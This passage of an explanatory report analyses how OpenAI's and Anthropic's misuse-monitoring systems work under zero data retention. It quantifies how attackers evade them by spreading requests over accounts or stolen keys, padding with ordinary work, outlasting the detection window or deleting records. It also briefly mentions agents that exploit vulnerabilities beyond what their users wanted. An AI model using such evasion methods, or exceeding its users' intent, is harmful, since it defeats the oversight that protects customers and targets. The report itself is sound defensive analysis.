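A system cannot detect a pattern over time unless it keeps some information about earlier requests, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). A provider has some choice about what to keep and where. It can keep only numbers computed from the text, have the customer store the text and use software to read it there, or store the encrypted text itself and bar its own staff from reading it.

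### Adding up weak evidence

A provider that deletes every prompt can still keep a running total of how suspicious each user's requests have been. Suppose each of a user's requests is 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. One such request is almost worthless as evidence. But if the requests are independent, each of them multiplies the odds by 1.2, so after *n* requests

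odds that the user is an attacker = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ

Forty requests multiply the odds by about 1,470, and 70 multiply them by about 349,000. If the odds start at 1 to 100,000, they reach about 1 to 68 after 40 requests and 3.5 to 1 after 70. The provider can track this without keeping any text, by storing one number per user and updating it while each request is running.

Any error in the ratio grows just as quickly. If the true ratio is 1.1, the odds after 70 requests are about 1 to 127. A provider would struggle to tell a ratio of 1.1 from one of 1.2 for a hospital or law firm whose text it has never read.

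The requests also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Someone debugging one program might send 40 requests that all look slightly suspicious for the same reason. If every ten of them amount to one piece of evidence, the odds only double. An attacker can also lower the total by mixing in ordinary work. If attackers are 0.9 times as likely as other users to send an ordinary request, adding 40 of these to 40 suspicious ones leaves the odds at about 1 to 4,600. A penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission, could build up the same total as a criminal.

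Even when the sum is right, odds of 3.5 to 1 mean that about 22% of the users who reach that total are innocent, and the provider has no text to help it identify them. It could reasonably apply a stricter threshold to such a user or ask the customer for an explanation, but a ban would be hard to justify on the total alone.

### Linking the requests

The calculation works only if the provider knows that all the requests came from one person. An attacker who spreads 70 requests evenly over seven accounts sends ten from each. The odds for each account are then about 1 to 16,000, and none looks worth investigating. The provider can combine the totals only if it can link the accounts through a shared payment method or network address, which it keeps on record even under zero data retention (ZDR).

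The opposite problem, described earlier, arises when a provider sees all of an app's users as one account. The provider can ask the developer to attach a pseudonymous ID to each request. OpenAI's API has a field for this ID, called a safety identifier. The developer can fill it with a hash of the username, which is a code that stays the same each time but does not show the name. The provider can then keep a total for each person and restrict one user without cutting off the whole app.

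The IDs are only as reliable as whoever supplies them. A person who re-registers with the app under another email address gets a new ID and a new total. A thief who sends requests directly with a stolen API key can invent an ID for each request. The IDs therefore work best for honest companies with careless or malicious users.

### What a total cannot show

Suppose an attacker divides a project into parts that ordinary users request just as often as attackers do. The likelihood ratio for each part is 1, so multiplying the ratios still gives 1, even after a thousand requests. The evidence is in how the parts fit together. For instance, three questions might concern the same company's network, but that connection is lost when each question is reduced to a separate score.

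A provider could keep a record of which components of known attacks a user has obtained, which would be more informative than a score. Isak and Dressman's Magnet, described earlier, marks these components. A language model could add the marks while the request is running, and the provider could then delete the text. The marks would show when a user had collected most of the parts of an attack, but only if experts had listed that attack in advance.

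But records that reveal more about an attack also reveal more about the customer. A mark meaning that the user obtained a working copy of a bank's login page is nearly a summary of the model's answer. An embedding, which represents the meaning of a whole request, may hold even more. A customer with ZDR could reasonably argue that these records are content, whatever the provider calls them.

OpenAI already seems to receive some signals about ZDR traffic. In its August 2026 preview of a new monitoring system, OpenAI compared the system's narrow alerts about the type of activity to those from its existing safety systems. It didn't say how long it keeps the alerts or whether it adds them up over time.

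### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) stores the text in the customer's cloud account, where it remains available for comparison across requests. Anthropic developed EFS after customers objected to the company storing the text itself for 30 days, and opened a public beta to eligible organizations on November 23, 2026.

Suppose an employee at a bank uses Claude over ten days to study a weakness in another company's software, write a remote-access tool and find out which security products would detect it. He works on each task in a separate session. Anthropic's inline classifiers check every request as it runs and flag none of them.

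After each request, the system copies the prompt and answer to storage the bank controls at Amazon or Google, and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The records may also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The bank holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps an audit log. Metz reports that the bank must keep the records for 30 days.

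Anthropic's software then scans the stored records for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs this software and the data stays within that company's environment, according to Help Net Security.

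If the software connects the employee's sessions, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the report includes the harm category, the case status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The bank can retrieve the report from its storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert, but cannot open the transcripts.

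The bank's security staff then investigate. They might find that the employee belongs to an authorized testing team and that the other company hired the bank to test its software, or that he has no permission. They decide how to respond, then report back to Anthropic.

It isn't entirely clear how the bank's security teams read the flagged conversations. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly, even though the customer controls the keys. Yet Abdullahi writes that security teams review the flagged transcripts. The bank may have to look up the transcript IDs in its own logs, or Anthropic may provide a way to open flagged records. If the bank needs its own logs, EFS doesn't replace them, and a customer without logs could receive an alert it cannot check.

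This matters most when a thief uses the bank's API key. The system writes the records instead of relying on the bank's software to do it, so EFS should capture requests the thief sends directly to Anthropic, which the bank's logs would miss. A Safety Case full of transcript IDs the bank has never seen would be a strong sign of theft. But somebody would still have to read the transcripts to find out which organizations the thief attacked.

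The beta covers less than Anthropic planned. In September, Anthropic listed Claude Code, Claude Enterprise and Microsoft Foundry among the products that EFS would support. The beta is available through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and the version of Anthropic's platform sold on AWS. Support for Foundry is still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested the system privately before the beta.

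### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), about two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. In the version called ZDR with PSP, the customer sets up storage that it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems read related interactions together to look for patterns.

Under this arrangement, the bank would receive the full alert about its employee, while OpenAI's staff would see only its category and severity. OpenAI would use these to decide whether to act against the account. In OpenAI's preview, the bank does the initial investigation. It can search its own systems and send OpenAI information if it wants to appeal or explain what the employee was doing.

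If the bank appealed, OpenAI's staff would have the software's rating of "cyber, high severity" and the bank's explanation, perhaps with a selection of prompts. They could not open the stored conversation to check whether the rating or the explanation was right. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how the system would handle false positives.

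OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By November 23, OpenAI listed ZDR with PSP in its API documentation as a separate option from ordinary ZDR. It referred customers to a guide for the technical requirements and to the white paper for more on how PSP works. The preview did not specify how long customers must store their text or on whose machines the software would run.

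### Private Retention with PSP

OpenAI can also store the text itself. It can make certain models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after notifying the customer in writing. Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps that customer's content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Software may review the logs, but staff may not unless the law requires it. The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies.

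Private Retention is less intrusive than Safety Retention, but it seems easier for OpenAI to impose because OpenAI does not limit it to cases of severe risk. The setting covers OpenAI's Chat Completions, Responses and Decisions API interfaces. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can still send patient data through eligible interfaces, even though OpenAI stores it.

The November description of Private Retention says the logs are encrypted but doesn't say who holds the keys. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store text on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff have no copy of. Private Retention may or may not be that option. OpenAI's staff can't read the logs if the customer holds the only keys, but if OpenAI holds them, the customer depends on OpenAI's internal controls. The exception for human review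 required by law suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs in at least some cases.

The logs may also be incomplete. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests from the Decisions API, which it says follows the same policy as Responses. If the sample is a random 5% of requests and an attacker splits a task into six parts that trigger no flags, the chance that the sample includes at least two of the parts is about 3%. OpenAI could do much better by sampling all of one user's requests for a period, but it doesn't say how it chooses the sample.

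The table compares the arrangements. The first row describes what a provider could do with scores alone, not a product with that name.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who holds the keys | What software reads | What the provider's staff see | Who reviews a flag | How a customer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and counts only | Nowhere after the request | No stored text to encrypt | Each request as it runs, then past scores | Scores, counts and account records | Software; the customer if it has logs | With its own logs |
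| Anthropic, EFS | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Stored prompts, answers and possibly reasoning | Alerts and metadata | Customer's security staff | By reporting its findings to Anthropic |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Customer | Related interactions | Category and severity | Customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | By sharing information it chooses |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure | Unclear | Stored logs | No text, unless the law requires it | Software, and the customer from its own systems | By sharing information it chooses |

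All three arrangements that store text could help with the earlier problem of finding past uses of a newly discovered jailbreak. A provider could run its updated classifier over the stored text without any employee reading it. Neither company lists this among its plans, but the designs seem to allow it.

### Is it still zero retention?

The obvious complaint is that the text still exists. When Anthropic announced EFS, The Stack observed that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Gogia similarly argues that OpenAI's system has moved the burden of investigation to the customer, not removed it.

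Whether this counts as ZDR depends on whose storage the term refers to. In provider contracts it normally refers to the provider's, so the label is accurate for EFS and for ZDR with PSP. Private Retention does not meet that definition, and OpenAI does not call it ZDR. But the prompts still exist under all three, which someone who hears "zero retention" may not realize.

The companies can fairly reply that many customers objected mainly to the provider keeping a copy its staff could read, and EFS avoids this. Eight members of a group representing large US banks helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

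Help Net Security points out that the more than 100 companies Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers. Such companies often have a security department, a cloud account and a legal duty to keep many records, so one more encrypted log may be little extra burden. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and Metz reports that the company expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with customers' existing cloud spending.

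A small law firm that deletes its drafts to protect its clients, however, would have to set up and pay for storage of the same text it wanted to delete. A hacker who broke into the firm's cloud account might find a month of encrypted prompts, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask for them. The target would move from the provider's logs to the firm's storage, which is probably less secure. For customers like this, ordinary ZDR gives more privacy than either replacement.

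OpenAI still lists ordinary ZDR as a separate setting, but Anthropic has described ZDR on its Fable models as a temporary measure until EFS is ready. A firm that wants ZDR may therefore eventually have to accept storage or use a less capable model.

### Customers investigating their own staff

Both systems depend on the customer to find out what a flag means. An honest customer is well placed to do this, as the previous section explained, and regulated companies asked to have their own staff do it.

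However, a customer might report real misuse as a false alarm to protect itself. The person reviewing the alert might also be the one who caused it, particularly at a small company with few security staff. The provider can't read the transcript to check.

The provider still has its own alert, which limits how much the customer can hide. If a bank reports five high-severity cyber alerts in a month as false alarms, Anthropic or OpenAI can ask for more evidence or restrict the account. OpenAI explicitly reserves enforcement decisions for itself. But neither company can distinguish a dishonest bank from one whose normal work the software wrongly flags, so a penalty based on the number of alerts would affect both in the same way.

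Customers also have to provide staff to review alerts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested across accounts, described earlier, wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a company with 20,000 conversations a day would get about 290 false alerts, which would take roughly 25 hours to review at five minutes each. Anthropic presumably sets its threshold much higher, since few customers would tolerate that workload, but customers would have no easy way to know how many attacks the software then misses.

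### Missing records and short windows

The software can compare only the records that reach the customer's storage. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests made through the Messages API, the main interface for sending prompts to Claude, in an environment the customer has configured for EFS. According to Exame, it does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents.

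Records could also disappear after they arrive. An administrator who can change the storage settings might delete a week of data to hide something. The provider could detect this by comparing the number of records in storage with the number of requests it billed, but it is unknown whether either company does so.

Anthropic says the software analyzes "a rolling window of traffic" but doesn't say how long the window is, as Help Net Security noted in September. For customers that delete records as soon as they may, the window can't be longer than the 30 days of storage, but it could be much shorter. If it were a week, an attacker who waited eight days between the parts of a task would never have two of them in the window at once. Metz describes 15-minute scans, but that could mean either that a scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic.

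Anthropic has a reasonable motive for keeping the length secret, since publishing it would help attackers plan. But without knowing the length, customers can't judge how much protection they get in return for storing the text.

### Attacks that use several customers' accounts

Storing each customer's text separately makes it harder to connect the parts of an attack that uses keys stolen from several customers. If it takes three parts to recognize a task, and the thief sends only two through each customer's key, none of the customers gets an alert.

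Both providers say they want to catch coordination between accounts. Anthropic argued in September that detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI listed attackers who coordinate across accounts among the risks PSP should address. The software could certainly compare the accounts of a single customer, who may have many, but neither announcement explains how it would compare the accounts of different customers.

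The provider could link some cases by comparing the times and source network addresses of alerts, but only if each company's share of the attack is suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

To connect fragments that produce no alerts, the software would have to send something out of each customer's storage, such as embeddings, or read several customers' records together. Sending embeddings would again give the provider information derived from the content. Reading the records together would require several customers to let the same software use their keys, which a bank might not want to do if one of the others were a rival. Anthropic faces a further difficulty because Amazon and Google each operate EFS within their own environments. If an attack used Claude through both clouds, its records would be split between Amazon's customers and Google's, under separate operators.

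One advantage of Private Retention is that OpenAI's software could in principle compare all the customers on that setting, because OpenAI holds their logs on its own infrastructure. There may be few such customers, though, and an attacker with stolen keys would also be using accounts on other settings.

### Trusting the software

Customer-held keys prevent the provider's staff from opening the records on their own, but the monitoring software has to read the decrypted text. The customer must therefore trust that the software sends out only the alert. The customer's audit log can help a little, since it might show that the software opened 8,000 records on Tuesday, but not what the software did with them.

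Gogia sees nothing unusual in detecting threats from derived signals, which the security industry has done for a generation. He considers verification the hard part, because customers have no way to confirm that the system behaves as described.

Hardware can provide some of that evidence. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation as ways to give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Confidential computing runs software in an isolated part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot inspect. With remote attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the customer compares this with the fingerprint of a version someone has examined and approved.

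The fingerprint changes with every update, however, and safety software changes often. After Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within weeks. If every customer had to examine such an update first, attackers could keep using the old weakness in the meantime. If customers accept updates automatically, attestation establishes that the provider's latest software is running, but not that it is harmless. An outside auditor could examine each version for all customers, but would need to work quickly. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates as an unsolved problem, along with appeals, incidents and whom each part of the system has to trust.

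OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to protect prompts and answers while the model processes them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the test in late November. It is open to a small number of customers, and OpenAI has not disclosed in detail how the technology works, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. If OpenAI's own servers can't expose the text outside the protected hardware, the inline classifiers will have to run inside it too, as would any second model that currently receives suspicious text for checking.

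Anthropic's September announcement and OpenAI's August preview describe what their monitoring should do, but neither gives a detection rate, a false-positive rate or the result of an outside test, so customers cannot tell from them whether it catches anything. In the endorsements that Anthropic published, customers praise their control over the data, which is decent evidence that the design meets their privacy requirements but doesn't show how many attacks it stops. Academic systems that compare conversations catch more attacks than those that don't, but those results came from different software tested on artificial attacks.

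A large customer could test part of this itself without seeing any code. With the provider's permission, the bank's security team could stage an attack, split it over several sessions and employees, and see whether a Safety Case arrived. It could vary the number of days between the parts to estimate the length of the window, and run a month of ordinary work to count the false alarms. The results would apply only to the attacks and software version it tested.
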